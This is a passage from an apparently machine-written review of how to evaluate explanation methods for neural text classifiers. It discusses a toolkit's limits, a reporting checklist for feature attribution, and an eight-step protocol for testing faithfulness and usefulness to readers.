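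EvalxNLP doesn't cover rule-based or counterfactual explanations. Two of its four faithfulness measures are "soft" removal tests, which can favour explainers whose scores are higher on average. It also doesn't test whether explanations help readers. Dhaini and colleagues recruited 20 people, but asked them to rate the toolkit itself.

The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is the most detailed of the three proposals about settings. According to its ten items, researchers should state, among other things, which output they explained, what counts as a feature, what replaced absent features, and how many samples and which seeds they used. They should also report at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability, and a check against a network with randomised weights or a dataset with shuffled labels. Meeting these requirements would have cleared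 up much of the confusion over results for "integrated gradients".

Sarpong and Commey also suggest how to investigate a disagreement between two attribution methods. The researcher first checks that both explain the same output in the same units, then compares their reference inputs and their treatment of absent features. The researcher then estimates each method's sampling error by running it with a larger budget. The methods really disagree only if the settings match and sampling error can't explain the difference. This procedure would be a good way to investigate SHAP's −0.10 in Cesarini and colleagues' results.

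Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and exclude rule-based and counterfactual explanations. Stating the settings doesn't make them equal, so two explainers could satisfy all ten items with highlights of different lengths and very different numbers of queries.

### A short protocol

The steps below apply the criteria to a neural text classifier that returns a score for each label. If the classifier returns only labels, the tester can instead count how often they change.

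1. Decide what readers will use the explanations for. Write down the claim that each form makes and the test for it before running anything.
2. Run every explainer on f or another small classifier with known rules. Fix or drop any explainer that presents an inert word as decisive.
3. Draw 400 texts that the neural classifier hasn't seen in training, including as many errors as possible up to half. With 400 texts, a success rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. Report errors and correct predictions separately.
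4. Limit each explanation to three words. Run each explainer with at most 1,000 and then at most 5,000 queries per text, using five seeds. Count timeouts and missing explanations as failures.
5. Measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency for highlights. For rules, measure precision on new altered copies and on real texts, along with coverage. For counterfactuals, measure the flip rate and check whether every edit was necessary. Where a test removes words, repeat it with a mask token and with plausible replacement words.
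6. Score random choices of the same length in the same way. A text with 12 distinct words has only 298 sets of one to three words, so on short texts the tester can try them all and find the best possible highlight and the smallest counterfactual rule.
7. Compare explainers text by text, and calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the texts.
8. Randomly assign people to one form of explanation or to none, and ask them to predict the classifier's labels for altered texts. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 360 independent answers per group, and more if each person answers several questions. Report accuracy, time and ratings in a separate table from the faithfulness results.
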